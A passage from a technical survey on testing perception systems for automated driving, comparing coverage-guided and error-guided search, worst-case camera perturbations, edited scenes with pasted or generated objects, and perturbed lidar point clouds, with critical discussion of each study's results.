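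The team found several thousand failures in total. They then retrained the detector on the original training images plus the failing images, producing 16 versions with the coverage condition and four without it. The table gives the average relative change in mAP. The corrupted images have the 15 corruptions from the 2019 benchmark by Michaelis and colleagues.

| Bugs used in retraining | Evaluated on | With coverage condition | Without |
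|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perturbations | clean images | +26.3% | +25.9% |
| Ordinary perturbations | corrupted images | +36.7% | +39.3% |
| Ordinary perturbations | adversarial images | +60.3% | +63.5% |
| Adversarial images | clean images | +26.4% | +27.2% |
| Adversarial images | corrupted images | +35.9% | +36.4% |
| Adversarial images | adversarial images | +63.5% | +67.2% |

Retraining improved every score, but the coverage condition didn't help. The versions without it did slightly better in five of the six comparisons, though the differences are too small to show that coverage does harm. The two versions retrained on ordinary perturbations without coverage gained 58% and 69% on adversarial images, a far larger gap than the one between the averages with and without coverage. The coverage condition can also only reduce the number of bugs that qualify, so the versions that used it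 may have had fewer new training images.

The large gains call for some caution. A 26% rise took clean mAP from 43.5% to about 55%, which is a lot for a procedure meant to improve robustness. The team added both the original and the perturbed version of each failing image to the training set, so the retrained detectors also saw many new photographs of people. The team did not retrain a detector on an equal number of randomly chosen new images, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the bugs and how much from having more data.

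Their baseline measurements may explain why coverage was a poor guide. The standard corruptions reduced the detector's mAP from 43.5% to 25.3%, but neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5 barely changed, from 56.4% on the clean images to 56.1% on the corrupted ones. A search for higher coverage would therefore not have favored the corrupted images.

The experiment is a limited test of guided search. In the opening rounds, the program sampled images at random and used coverage only to decide which failures to keep. Coverage affected what the program perturbed next only in the later rounds, through those saved failures. A fuzzer that checked coverage after every change might find different failures.

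### The dispute over coverage

Most of the other evidence comes from classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studied 100 classifiers of small images. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with a score that estimates how large a change a network can withstand, and no significant correlation with the study's other measure of robustness. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that the coverage of a set of test inputs was a poor indicator of how many faults the set reveals. Pavlitskaya and colleagues report that Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found fewer failing inputs when they took neuron coverage into account.

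The comparison with code is also imperfect, because a neuron below the threshold still passes its value to the next layer, whereas a line of code that doesn't run has no effect on the result. Coverage also doesn't account for combinations of neurons. In the toy network, a fourth image that strongly activated neurons 2 and 4 together would leave coverage at 75%, because images B and C had already covered them separately. The fuzzer would discard the image even though no earlier one had produced that combination.

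The best defense of coverage-guided testing accepts much of this criticism. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) argue that the single neuron is the wrong unit to measure, because the neurons in a layer work together. Their alternative, neural coverage (NLC), measures how widely the activations in each layer spread and how they vary together. They report that perturbations guided by NLC exposed more errors, and more varied ones, while keeping the images more natural. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), gives some independent support for using coverage. It found coverage-driven methods less effective than gradient-based ones, which use the network's internals to calculate which pixel changes will increase the error. But retraining with the gradient-based methods did not repair the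 defects that the coverage-driven methods had uncovered, so a tester who used only gradients would probably miss some failures.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) describe problems with NLC too, in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its activations. Two tests with activations of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding tests with +5 and −5 reduces it to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5, so adding tests has lowered the coverage. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the score varied by up to 10.4%. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, which undermines the claim that NLC describes the whole network. However, they consider the experiment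 on guiding perturbations properly designed, so the defenders' best result still stands, at least for the networks tested.

Evidence from language models is less encouraging. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that inputs that cause errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs that merely contain noise. Coverage seems to increase mainly when an input is new, whether or not the model gets it wrong. Guiding the search by coverage yielded 4.56% more adversarial inputs according to the paper's abstract, or 3.35% more according to its introduction.

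Calculating coverage also takes time. Yuan and colleagues found that fuzzers using the older criteria spent over 80% of their time on it. In the same time, a random sampler could have run the network about five times as often. Yuan's team rewrote the calculation to run over 100 times faster, so the delay is mainly a problem with the older code, but a comparison that counts only detector runs still leaves out the time spent on coverage.

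Coverage is thus a bad measure of whether a detector has been tested enough. Its value for guiding a search is less settled, partly because few researchers have measured it separately. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, 36 papers report how many failing inputs a coverage-guided tool generated, and only eight examine what the guidance contributed. The crowd experiment gives testers little reason to use coverage guidance on a person detector.

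### Searching by the size of the error

A search can instead score each perturbed image by how wrong the detector's output is, then try variations of the highest-scoring images. Some lidar testers do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which changes make the detector less accurate.

An evolutionary search scores a population of perturbations, keeps the better ones, mixes pairs of them, makes small random changes and repeats. Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022), in *Butterfly Effect Attack*, used this method to look for small changes in one part of a street image that disturb detections in another. Each perturbation was a pattern of numbers to add to the pixels. The search ran for 100 generations with a population of 101, or roughly 10,000 detector runs per image.

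The team wanted small patterns that caused large errors and lay far from any detected object. These goals conflict, since a stronger pattern usually causes larger errors. The search therefore gave priority to patterns that no other pattern beat on all three goals, and among those, to the ones least like the rest.

To score the error, the program matches each box from the original image with the best-overlapping box of the same class in the perturbed image, then averages the IoUs. A score of 1 means none of the original boxes changed. If there were two cars and one box shifted to an IoU of 0.6 while the other disappeared, the score would be (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3. New false objects don't affect the score, because the calculation starts from the original boxes. The search found some anyway, but it might have found more if the score had included them.

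Doan's team tested 25 trained copies of YOLOv5 and 25 of DETR, a transformer-based detector, on 16 KITTI images. They changed pixels only in the right half of each image and examined the boxes in the unchanged left half. Boxes shrank, and the detectors missed objects they had found before or reported ones that didn't exist. Sometimes they found an object they had previously missed. DETR was more susceptible than YOLOv5. In one example, a very small perturbation on the right shrank DETR's box around a car on the left, while much stronger noise had no visible effect on YOLOv5. Doan and colleagues think the attention mechanism may be responsible, because it lets any two regions of the image influence each other directly.

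The images show that such effects exist, and the 25 copies per design make it less likely that one badly trained network explains the difference. But the paper presents its results mostly as plots and examples and does not compare the search with random noise at an equal search budget, so it isn't clear how much evolution contributed. A camera also wouldn't record this kind of noise in exactly half of an image. The main lesson for testers is that a detection network can miss a cyclist because of something on the other side of the street, so checking only the pixels around the cyclist may not explain the miss.

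### Ten bird's-eye-view detectors

A more realistic search uses only image changes that cameras produce. In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* (AAAI 2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues varied colour, image position and scale, and motion blur. They tested detectors that combine images from all the cameras around a car to place objects on a map seen from above. The images came from nuScenes, a driving dataset in which a detection counts as correct if its centre on the map is close enough to the real object's centre.

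AP is a poor guide for a search here, because it can stay the same until a detection crosses the distance limit. The team replaced it with a sum over all V labelled objects:

L = Σ_v min(D_v, τ)

where D_v is the distance from object v to the nearest predicted box of the same class and τ is the limit. Take a limit of 2 metres and a car whose predicted position is off by 0.5 metres. A perturbation that increases the error to 1.2 metres leaves the match intact but raises L by 0.7, so the search can follow it. Once the error exceeds 2 metres, the car's contribution stays at 2, and the search can gain only by disturbing other objects.

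The search itself divides the range of permitted settings into thirds, tests the centre of each part and divides the promising parts again. It ranks them by

I = L + ½ · δ · K

where δ is the width of the part and K is the steepest change in L observed nearby. The second term favours large parts that might still contain something worse. For example, a part with L = 40, δ = 1/9 and K = 30 gets 41.7, while one with L = 38, δ = 1/3 and the same K gets 43, so the search divides the larger part first even though its centre did less damage.

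The team compared this search with random sampling on five frames, using 2,000 detector runs for each method. The detector was PETR, tested with two different networks for turning pixels into features. The table gives the average number of objects still matched per frame. "Full strength" is the worse result from two tests with every setting at its upper or lower limit.

| Network and perturbation | Clean | Full strength | Random | Guided |
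|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, colour | 38.4 | 23.4 | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| ResNet50, scale and shift | 38.4 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 14.4 |
| ResNet50, motion blur | 38.4 | 36.0 | 23.6 | 21.4 |
| VoVNet, colour | 36.4 | 27.2 | 27.6 | 26.0 |
| VoVNet, scale and shift | 36.4 | 13.4 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| VoVNet, motion blur | 36.4 | 30.4 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

The guided search caused the most loss in every case, but random sampling caused 78% to 92% as much. For colour, two tests at full strength caused nearly as much loss as 2,000 guided ones. For motion blur, however, full strength left VoVNet with 30.4 matched objects, while random sampling found settings that left only 9.8. A tester who applied only the strongest setting would have concluded that blur had little effect. With so few frames, the small differences in the table might be due to chance, but the motion blur gap is hard to explain that way.

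Bayesian optimization, another guided method, fits a statistical model to earlier results and uses it to choose the next setting. With colour changes, it reduced matches further, to 19.8 and 24.8. It took 55 minutes for ResNet50, compared with about 10 for the search in the table, so methods with the same number of runs can need different amounts of computing time.

The team then searched for the worst perturbation of each frame in a small nuScenes validation set, with up to 2,500 runs each, and ranked ten detectors. These are the mAP scores for some of them:

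| Detector | Clean | Colour | Scale and shift | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolarFormer (ResNet101) | 0.367 | 0.282 | 0.149 | 0.229 |
| ORA3D | 0.359 | 0.276 | 0.127 | 0.199 |
| PETR (VoVNet, high resolution) | 0.380 | 0.184 | 0.105 | 0.093 |
| DETR3D | 0.313 | 0.227 | 0.129 | 0.169 |
| BEVDet | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

PETR had the best clean score of these five but lost much more under colour changes and blur than PolarFormer did. Most surprisingly, BEVDet lost all its precision under every type of perturbation, although it had shown considerable resilience in an earlier benchmark with natural corruptions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the way BEVDet alters its training images may have weakened it, though they did not test this.

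A score of exactly zero in three such different conditions is also a reason to check the test setup. The paper does not report how BEVDet performed under random perturbations from the same ranges. Those results would help show whether the detector is unusually fragile or the test had a technical fault. If the zero scores are confirmed, they clearly show a weakness that was not visible in average scores.

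In a further test on 150 scenes, the team optimized perturbations for only two frames per scene and reused each on the frames that followed. The mAP of BEVFormer, a detector that can use earlier frames, fell from 0.132 to below 0.01 when it used only the current frame, and from 0.370 to between 0.181 and 0.267 when it also used earlier ones. A perturbation can therefore stay harmful over many frames, as a camera fault would, and using earlier frames reduces the damage. The random baseline did much less harm, but it had only five tries per frame, so this comparison is weak evidence that guidance helps.

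### Why a worst case gives no failure rate

A worst-case search looks for the setting θ with the largest error within the permitted range. The failure rate on the road is a different quantity:

failure rate = ∫ F(θ) p(θ) dθ

where F(θ) is 1 if the detector fails at setting θ and 0 otherwise, and p(θ) describes how often each setting occurs. The search for a maximum doesn't involve p at all, so a longer search cannot supply it.

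Finding a failure doesn't show how often a detector will fail in use. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and one detector fails only between 0.700 and 0.701 while another fails everywhere above 0.5. A thorough search would find an equally bad failure in both, although their failure rates would be 0.1% and 50% if every brightness were equally common. If a faulty camera always produced a brightness of 0.7005, both detectors would fail on every image from it. The share of failures among the search's own tests doesn't give the failure rate in use either, because the search deliberately returns to settings that cause failures. This bias needs separate statistical treatment.

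The permitted range may also include combinations that hardly ever occur. Wang and colleagues choose the blur separately for each camera, but a real car's motion blurs the images from all its cameras in related ways. Colour differences between cameras seem more plausible, for instance after a garage replaces one of them.

The worst case found is still useful because it can show that a detector fails a requirement. If the detector must cope with any image shift of up to 10%, for example, one realistic failure within that range is enough. Finding no failure proves much less, because the search may have missed a narrow band of failing settings. To rule that out, the tester would need a proven limit on how quickly the error can change between neighbouring settings, but this search only estimates that limit from the points it has tested. Testing a few hundred random settings around a known failure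 on new images would show whether the failure covers a narrow band or a wide region.

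## Scenes edited so that the right answer is known

Blur, noise and colour changes leave the same cars and pedestrians in the picture. A detector may handle all of these and still fail when a pedestrian steps in front of a bus, for instance because its training data contained few such scenes. To check for such failures, a tester can add, move or alter an object in a recorded scene and change the stored label to match, so the right answer is known without new annotation. Editing the label is usually easy, but making an edited picture that a real camera could have taken is much harder.

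### Pasting in a car or a person

Woodlief and colleagues built semSensFuzz, which edits street photographs from Cityscapes, to test semantic segmentation networks. These networks assign a class such as "road", "car" or "person" to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. Per-pixel labels are easy to edit, because the pixels under a pasted car become "car" pixels. With boxes, the tester also has to decide what to do with the box of a cyclist half covered by the pasted car, because datasets differ in whether the box covers only the visible part or the whole rider.

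The program first lists every car and person in the dataset, using the outlines in the labels. It then adds a car as follows:

1. Choose a base image that contains a road.
2. Pick a car at random from the list, leaving out any that another object partly hides or whose longest side is under 100 pixels (50 for people).
3. Locate the vanishing point in both images, which is where parallel lines such as lane markings seem to meet. The two points must lie in the same quarter of the picture.
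4. Check that the lower left corner of the car's bounding rectangle would be on the road.
5. Compare the median brightness of the car with that of the area it would cover. They may differ by about 2% of the brightness scale.
6. Copy the car to the same pixel position in the base image and write "car" into the label there.

If a check fails, the program tries another car. Producing one image takes about 0.6 seconds, a tiny fraction of the time needed to annotate a new one by hand. The program can also recolour a car already in the scene, which leaves the label unchanged. It shifts the hue of the whole car, so red brake lights may turn blue.

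The car keeps its pixel position because an object's size and vertical position in a photograph both depend on its distance from the camera. On flat ground, an object of height H at distance d appears fH/d pixels tall, and its base lies fh/d pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels and h is the height of the camera. With f = 1,000 and h = 1.5 metres (illustrative values), a person 1.7 metres tall and 10 metres away is 170 pixels tall, with feet 150 pixels below the horizon. If the person is pasted at the same pixel position into a base image whose horizon is 50 pixels lower, the feet are only 100 pixels below the horizon, and the person appears to be 15 metres away and 2.55 metres tall.

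Two vanishing points can be much more than 50 pixels apart and still lie in the same quarter of the picture, so step 3 lets some of these oversized cars through. A stricter match would produce better images but leave fewer cars to choose from.

### What the networks got wrong

The team produced 50,000 images with an added car, 50,000 with an added person and 50,000 with a recoloured car, and ran all 150,000 through each of five networks that ranked high on the Cityscapes benchmark. Before editing, the team had removed 42 of the 3,475 original images because the best network labelled less than 95% of their pixels correctly. On the remaining images, a wrong output was more likely to come from the edit.

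The team scored each network by the percentage of pixels it labelled correctly. They counted a drop of at least 1 percentage point after the edit as an inconsistency, and a drop of more than 10 points as an extreme one. They found 1,210 inconsistencies, about one in every 620 runs, caused by 884 edited images. Of these inconsistencies, 20 were extreme. The total was still rising when the testing ended.

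Added cars caused 877 of the inconsistencies, added people 280 and recoloured cars 53. Recolouring a car changes as many pixels as pasting in one of the same size, so the number of changed pixels does not explain the difference. In the three examples that Woodlief and colleagues discuss in detail, the network mislabelled an object that the pasted one partly covered. When a person stood in front of a bus, the network labelled the bus a train. When a car covered part of a truck, it labelled some of the truck a building and gave the rest no class, which lowered the score by 23.3 points.

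The comparison between cars and people is less informative, because errors on large objects exceed the threshold more easily. A Cityscapes image measures 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so 1 percentage point is about 21,000 pixels. The smallest person the program may add is 50 pixels tall and covers at most 2,500 pixels, so a network could miss that person completely and still pass the test.

The two networks that ranked highest on the benchmark, EfficientPS and NVIDIA's network, had the most inconsistencies, with 477 and 211. Together these were more than half of the total. Woodlief and colleagues suggest that the best performers may be more brittle under some conditions. Five networks are too few to establish this as a rule, but the result is a good reason not to choose a network by benchmark score alone.

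### When the failing picture is impossible

The three researchers then checked whether the failing images could be real photographs. They inspected every image that caused a drop of 5 points or more and a 10% sample of those that caused smaller drops. An image counted as a false positive if any of the three considered it unrealistic.

| Network | Drop of 1–5 points | 5–10 points | Over 10 points |
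|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | none found |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | none found |

For the two networks with the most inconsistencies, about half of the most dramatic failures came from scenes that could not exist, though the figures for large drops rest on few images. In some scenes, a pasted car was far too small for its surroundings or stood on top of a person walking a dog. The program deliberately allows objects to overlap in the picture, because partly hidden objects make a useful test, but it cannot detect whether they would also collide in the street. In other images, a car with a bright reflection stood under a cloudy sky. The program adds no shadows, so whether a reviewer accepts a sunny scene as realistic depends on how much the missing shadow bothers them.

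Unrealistic images can make up a large share of the failures even when they are rare among the edited images. In a made-up example, 1,000 of 10,000 edited images are unrealistic, and a network fails on 5% of those and 0.5% of the realistic ones. It then fails on 50 unrealistic images and 45 realistic ones, so a tenth of the images account for more than half of the failures.

*DILLEMA* (2025) presents a tool that edits images with language models and image generators, and reports how often people judged the edited images valid. They judged 299 of 300 randomly chosen edited images valid (99.7%), but only 82.7% of the edited images that an image classifier got wrong. Most of the classifier's failures were still genuine, but checking only a random sample would have greatly understated the share of failures that involved invalid images.

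Woodlief and colleagues tried to automate the check for realism by training a network on more than 48,000 real and edited images. The network learned to distinguish edited images from real ones, but not realistic edits from unrealistic ones. Teaching it that distinction would have required someone to sort about 24,000 edited images by hand.

They argue that false positives do little harm, because a person can reject an image in a few seconds and has only a few hundred to check. This is fair if the aim is to find and study some genuine errors. It doesn't help a tester who wants to report a failure rate or compare networks automatically, since the raw counts mix the network's errors with the editor's. The ranking of the five networks seems to hold despite this. If the false-positive rates for small drops applied to every inconsistency, EfficientPS would keep about 270 and NVIDIA's network about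 190, while none of the others could have more than about 150.

### Leaving the pasted object out of the verdict

Wang and Su present MetaOD, the insertion test for box detectors described earlier, in *Metamorphic Object Insertion for Testing Object Detection Systems*. The tool inserts an object taken from another image, and its rule applies only to the objects that were already in the scene.

MetaOD passes a detector that overlooks an odd-looking pasted pedestrian. This removes one source of false alarms but means MetaOD never tests whether the detector finds the added pedestrian. MetaOD reports far more failing images than semSensFuzz, but the two counts can't be compared because MetaOD fails an image if the detector loses one small box.

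MetaOD's selection and insertion steps are meant to produce natural-looking pictures, but a badly pasted object can still change the detector's boxes for nearby objects. *Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* (2021) proposes a more realistic method, which rebuilds vehicles in 3D from photographs, estimates the vanishing point of the new scene and places the vehicles in empty spaces. A 3D model lets the program draw a car from the angle its new position requires, which a flat cut-out doesn't allow.

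Another tool, *ObjTest*, can also remove or replace objects, and its developers used it on three sizes of YOLOv5. Users following its instructions pick clear, clean cut-outs by hand, so part of the realism check happens before any pasting. Removal is harder because the program must generate the background behind the missing object. When Woodlief and colleagues erased a car with an earlier image-filling network, the network left distortions and lighting effects that hinted at the car. A detector that still reports a car there may be responding to those traces.

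### Traffic lights that change colour and position

A traffic light is an easier object to edit, because it is small, has a standard shape and usually hangs clear of other objects. In Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, the label of each light consists of the corners of its box and its state, such as "stop". The tool has twelve transformations. Seven imitate weather and camera faults and leave the label as it is, while the other five change the lights themselves:

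| Edit | Change to the picture | Change to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Recolour | red becomes green and green becomes red, and the light is turned upside down | new state, same box |
| Move | the light shifts sideways by its own width, and the program fills the gap | box shifts by the same amount |
| Add | the program pastes in a copy of a light | extra box |
| Rotate | an upright light becomes horizontal, or the reverse | width and height swap around the same centre |
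| Scale | the program adds a margin to the picture and shrinks it to its old size | box shrinks with the picture |

Some of these edits require knowledge of traffic rules. The program recolours all the lights in an image together, so that two lights for the same lane never show conflicting signals. It also turns each light upside down so that the lit lamp is in the right position for its new colour, with red at the top and green at the bottom. Arrows need special treatment because a left arrow on a light rotated by 90 degrees points straight ahead.

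An error in the label formula would produce false failures on every image. For example, adding a 320-pixel margin to a picture 1,280 pixels wide scales everything by 1,280 / 1,600 = 0.8. A light 400 pixels from the centre moves to 320 pixels from it, so its label has to move by 80 pixels as well as shrink. The published formula uses the width of the box instead of the picture, which would reduce a box 20 pixels wide to 1.2 pixels. This is presumably a slip in the text, because hardly any detections would have matched labels that wrong, and scaling reduced accuracy less than any other edit.

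Lu and colleagues tested four detectors, each trained on two collections of traffic-light images, one of them recorded in California. Average mAP fell by 39.8% across all the transformations. Rotation lowered it most, by 63.9%, followed by motion blur at 63.5%, while scaling lowered it by 17.1%. Some detections failed because the detector missed the edited light, or found it but missed an unedited light elsewhere in the image. Detectors also sometimes mistook a car's rear light for a traffic light.

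Retraining on rotated traffic lights more than tripled the average mAP on the rotated test images from the Californian collection, probably because the detectors had originally been trained on few horizontal lights. This weakness matters mainly for cars that will drive where horizontal lights are common.

Three graduate students judged whether the edited images from the larger collection looked natural, which took two person-months. On average, they rejected 27.9% of the images per transformation. They rejected less than 10% for rain, overexposure, underexposure, motion blur and scaling, and between 32% and 56% for the others. Many of the rejected images with recoloured, moved, added or rotated lights had visible seams, because the original annotators had drawn the boxes too loosely, so the program cut out some background along with the light.

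In many of the rejected snow and fog images, even people could not see the traffic light. The label was still correct because the light was there, but a test also needs sensor data from which the right answer can be determined.

Lu and colleagues conclude that testers can use the images without cleaning them by hand. Their evidence supports this for retraining, because detectors that also learned from unnatural images did about as well on natural ones. The evidence is weaker for testing, because the original detectors lost less accuracy when the team removed the unnatural images from the test set. Some of the 39.8% loss therefore comes from pictures that no detector should have to handle.

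### Repainting a scene with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text description. It can change a sunny street into a desert road at dusk without a hand-written formula for dust or light, but it can also bend the road, which would make the stored label wrong.

In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to prevent this. They used images from a driving simulator and mainly tested four networks that steer a car along its lane. A failure meant that the simulated car left the lane or hit something, so the numbers do not apply directly to box detectors, but the problem of keeping the label true is the same.

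Instruction editing gives the model the whole image and a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting uses the simulator's exact marking of the road to repaint only the pixels outside it. Inpainting with refinement also adds some noise to the inpainted image and redraws all of it, guided by the edges of the original image, so that the road blends in better.

An automatic check compared the road before and after. A segmentation network marked the road in both images, and the program discarded any edit whose two road shapes scored below 0.9 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Adding up the published results for nine conditions, such as night and dust storm, gives these totals:

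| Method | Edits discarded by the check | Failures of the four driving networks |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | about 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 92 |

Instruction editing produced more than two thirds of the 600 failures. Its pictures also scored the lowest of the three methods when people rated images for realism, even though all the rated pictures had passed the road check. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic look may have misled the driving networks, or that the edited scenes may have differed more from the training data. Their measurements confirm the larger difference from the training data, but do not separate its effect from that of poor realism.

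The check made some mistakes. People compared 108 pairs of original and edited images and agreed on 87. Among these, the check accepted 3 in which people saw a different road and rejected 16 in which they saw the same one. Baresi and colleagues report these errors as 3% and 18% of the 87 pairs. But people judged only 23 of the pairs invalid, so the check accepted 13% of the invalid edits. Rejecting valid edits only wasted computing time.

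For a preliminary test in city traffic, Baresi and colleagues protected the pixels of pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights as well as the road, and checked each class separately. Someone testing a detector on recorded photographs could do the same with outlines from the stored labels. The team left out snow because a slippery road may change the correct steering angle, but a detector test could include it because snow doesn't change where the pedestrians are.

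Later tools use diffusion models to add objects, which brings back the problems of the pasted car. *R3D2* (2025) trains a model on rough renderings with inserted 3D objects, each paired with the original photograph showing the real ones. The model thus learns to correct whatever distinguishes an inserted car from a real one, including, in principle, the shadows that semSensFuzz leaves out.

A generated object may not fill the space that the tester intended, which makes a label written in advance wrong. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026), a system that produces training data for driving, therefore writes the final label after drawing the object. One model proposes a position, another draws the object, and a third locates it in the finished picture. A program then fits the 3D box to what is visible there. The system also checks the geometry and the changed pixels before deciding whether to keep the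 edit. In a test, this method would make the oracle depend on another detector. If that detector misses a barely visible pedestrian, the system may reject the edit and lose the kind of case that a tester wants.

Testers can measure how much the editing itself disturbs a detector by replacing a real object with a generated picture of the same object. *MObI* (2025) describes a model that fills a chosen 3D box in both the camera image and the lidar data, guided by a reference picture. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) reports a test of this model on 372 nuScenes objects, using reference pictures of the same objects taken at other times. A standard detector that had never trained on such images found the replaced objects with small errors, and its boxes for the other objects hardly moved. The scores cover only the replaced objects, because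 one object has little effect on the mAP of a whole scene.

The replacement slightly reduced detection performance, and a tester should allow for that loss when judging new scenes. As an invented example, suppose a detector finds every pedestrian in the original images, misses 3% after the replacement, and misses 8% of similar generated pedestrians placed in front of buses. Only about 5 of those 8 percentage points would be evidence that the detector has trouble detecting pedestrians in front of buses.

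## Perturbed lidar point clouds

Editing a camera image does not change the lidar data recorded with it, and many automated cars rely mainly on lidar to measure where objects are. Testers therefore perturb point clouds as well. Most image perturbations have no direct equivalent for point clouds, because a lidar measures distance instead of colour and takes far fewer measurements of each object than a camera does.

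### What a lidar measures

A lidar times the reflection, or return, of each laser pulse. If the return arrives after a time t, the surface is at a distance of ct/2, where c is the speed of light, because the pulse travels there and back. A return after 200 nanoseconds comes from a surface 30 metres away. For each point, the sensor records three coordinates and the intensity of the return.

Image blur has no sensible equivalent for lidar distances. If one beam hits a pedestrian at 10 metres and the next hits a wall at 30 metres, averaging the two distances puts a point at 20 metres, in empty air.

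Lidar beams spread out with distance, so distant objects return few points. If neighbouring beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° vertically, measurements at 10 metres are about 3.5 centimetres apart horizontally and 7 centimetres vertically. At that distance, a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall returns about 350 points. At 50 metres, both gaps are five times as large, and the same pedestrian returns about 14.

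Solid objects also stop beams from reaching whatever is behind them. A car 1.8 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres hides a strip of wall 5.4 metres wide at 30 metres. If a tester adds the car's points but leaves the wall's points in that strip, the result is a scene that no lidar could record.

### Fog, rain and lost beams

The simplest model of fog gives a pulse the same small chance of getting lost in every metre. If the chance is αd/n in each of n short steps, the pulse survives all of them with probability (1 − αd/n)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches

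P(d) = exp(−αd)

where d is the distance to the object and α sets the thickness of the fog. In the earlier haze example, light faded at β = 0.02 per metre. A lidar pulse crosses the haze twice, so α = 2β = 0.04 is a reasonable choice.

| Distance | Share of points that survive | Pedestrian's points in clear air | In fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.670 | 350 | 235 |
| 50 m | 0.135 | 14 | 2 |

The stored label still marks a pedestrian at 50 metres, but hardly any detector could recognize a person from two lidar points. The tester should check how many points remain inside the labelled box before counting such a miss as a failure.

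Real fog removes lidar points selectively. The receiver registers a return only if it is strong enough, so a dark coat disappears before a reflective number plate at the same distance. Droplets near the car also reflect some pulses, which creates points in empty air. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) tests a lidar system with a rain simulator that removes points, adds noise to the measured distances and inserts reflections from the drops.

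Sensor faults are easier to imitate. A tester can delete random points, whole beams or one region of the cloud, or add strong noise to a few points. The added noise roughly imitates crosstalk, which occurs when pulses from another car's lidar reach the sensor. *Robo3D* (2023) tests lidar-only models with missing beams, crosstalk and incomplete echoes.

### Inserting and moving objects

LiRTest, a tool from 2022, moves, turns and scales objects in a point cloud and checks the result with metamorphic relations. If T is the edit, s the original scene and b the detector's box for the edited object, the natural relation is

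D(T(s)) = (D(s) without b) together with T(b)

where D(s) is the set of boxes that the detector returns. If the tester moves a car 2 metres to the left, its box should move 2 metres to the left and the others should stay where they are. But the moved car may now hide a cyclist or reveal one, and then the other boxes should change. The relation therefore holds only if the tool works out which objects hide which.

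V2XGen, the tool mentioned earlier for cars that share lidar data, does this for several cars at once. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*, describe how it inserts a car:

1. It finds the road in every vehicle's point cloud and picks a spot where the new car would not touch anything.
2. It sends virtual beams from the position of each real lidar, with that sensor's number of beams and field of view, and adds a point wherever a beam hits a 3D model of the car.
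3. It deletes the background points behind the new car, and any of the new car's own points that a nearer object would hide.
4. It checks that at least one of the cooperating vehicles can see more than 10% of the new car.

Deleting a car from a point cloud leaves a shadow on the road with no points in it. V2XGen fills the shadow with simulated road. If the car had partly hidden other objects, V2XGen also adds new objects of the same size there.

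Twenty-two people compared V2XGen's scenes with those of older single-vehicle methods and mostly found V2XGen's more natural. Scenes still become less realistic with each edit. V2XGen's average score rose from 184 after one edit to 218 after three on a scale that compares a neural network's responses to real and edited point clouds, where lower is better. The older methods' average rose from 194 to 249.

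Guo and colleagues tested six detection systems that combine point clouds from several vehicles. Random edits to the scenes lowered AP by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. The tool then ranked its scenes by how many hidden or distant objects a system had missed and kept the worst 15%. In these scenes, the systems missed 31 to 45% of the objects hidden from the main car, compared with 17 to 28% in a random selection. The selected scenes were bound to have higher miss rates because the tool chose them for their misses. But retraining the systems on these scenes reduced errors on hidden objects by 55% on average in newly edited scenes.

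### Twenty-seven corruptions

Like the image benchmarks, the large lidar benchmarks use a fixed list of corruptions at several severities. In *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied 25 corruptions at six severities to 7,481 scenes and tested eight detectors. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) also included cameras, and tested 24 detectors with 27 corruptions at five severities, using the KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo datasets.

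The table shows four of the detectors. PV-RCNN and CenterPoint use only lidar, while Focals Conv and BEVFusion also use camera images. Weather and fast-moving objects affect both sensors in this benchmark, and the other corruptions in the table affect only the lidar. The KITTI scores are AP for cars and the nuScenes scores are mAP over ten classes with a looser matching rule, so scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

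| Corruption | PV-RCNN (KITTI) | Focals Conv (KITTI) | CenterPoint (nuScenes) | BEVFusion (nuScenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 85.9 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Thinned points | 82.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 | 67.8 |
| Gaussian noise on points | 65.1 | 82.1 | 45.8 | 60.6 |
| Fog | 79.5 | 44.6 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Rain | 51.6 | 41.3 | 56.1 | 66.1 |
| Snow | 52.4 | 34.8 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
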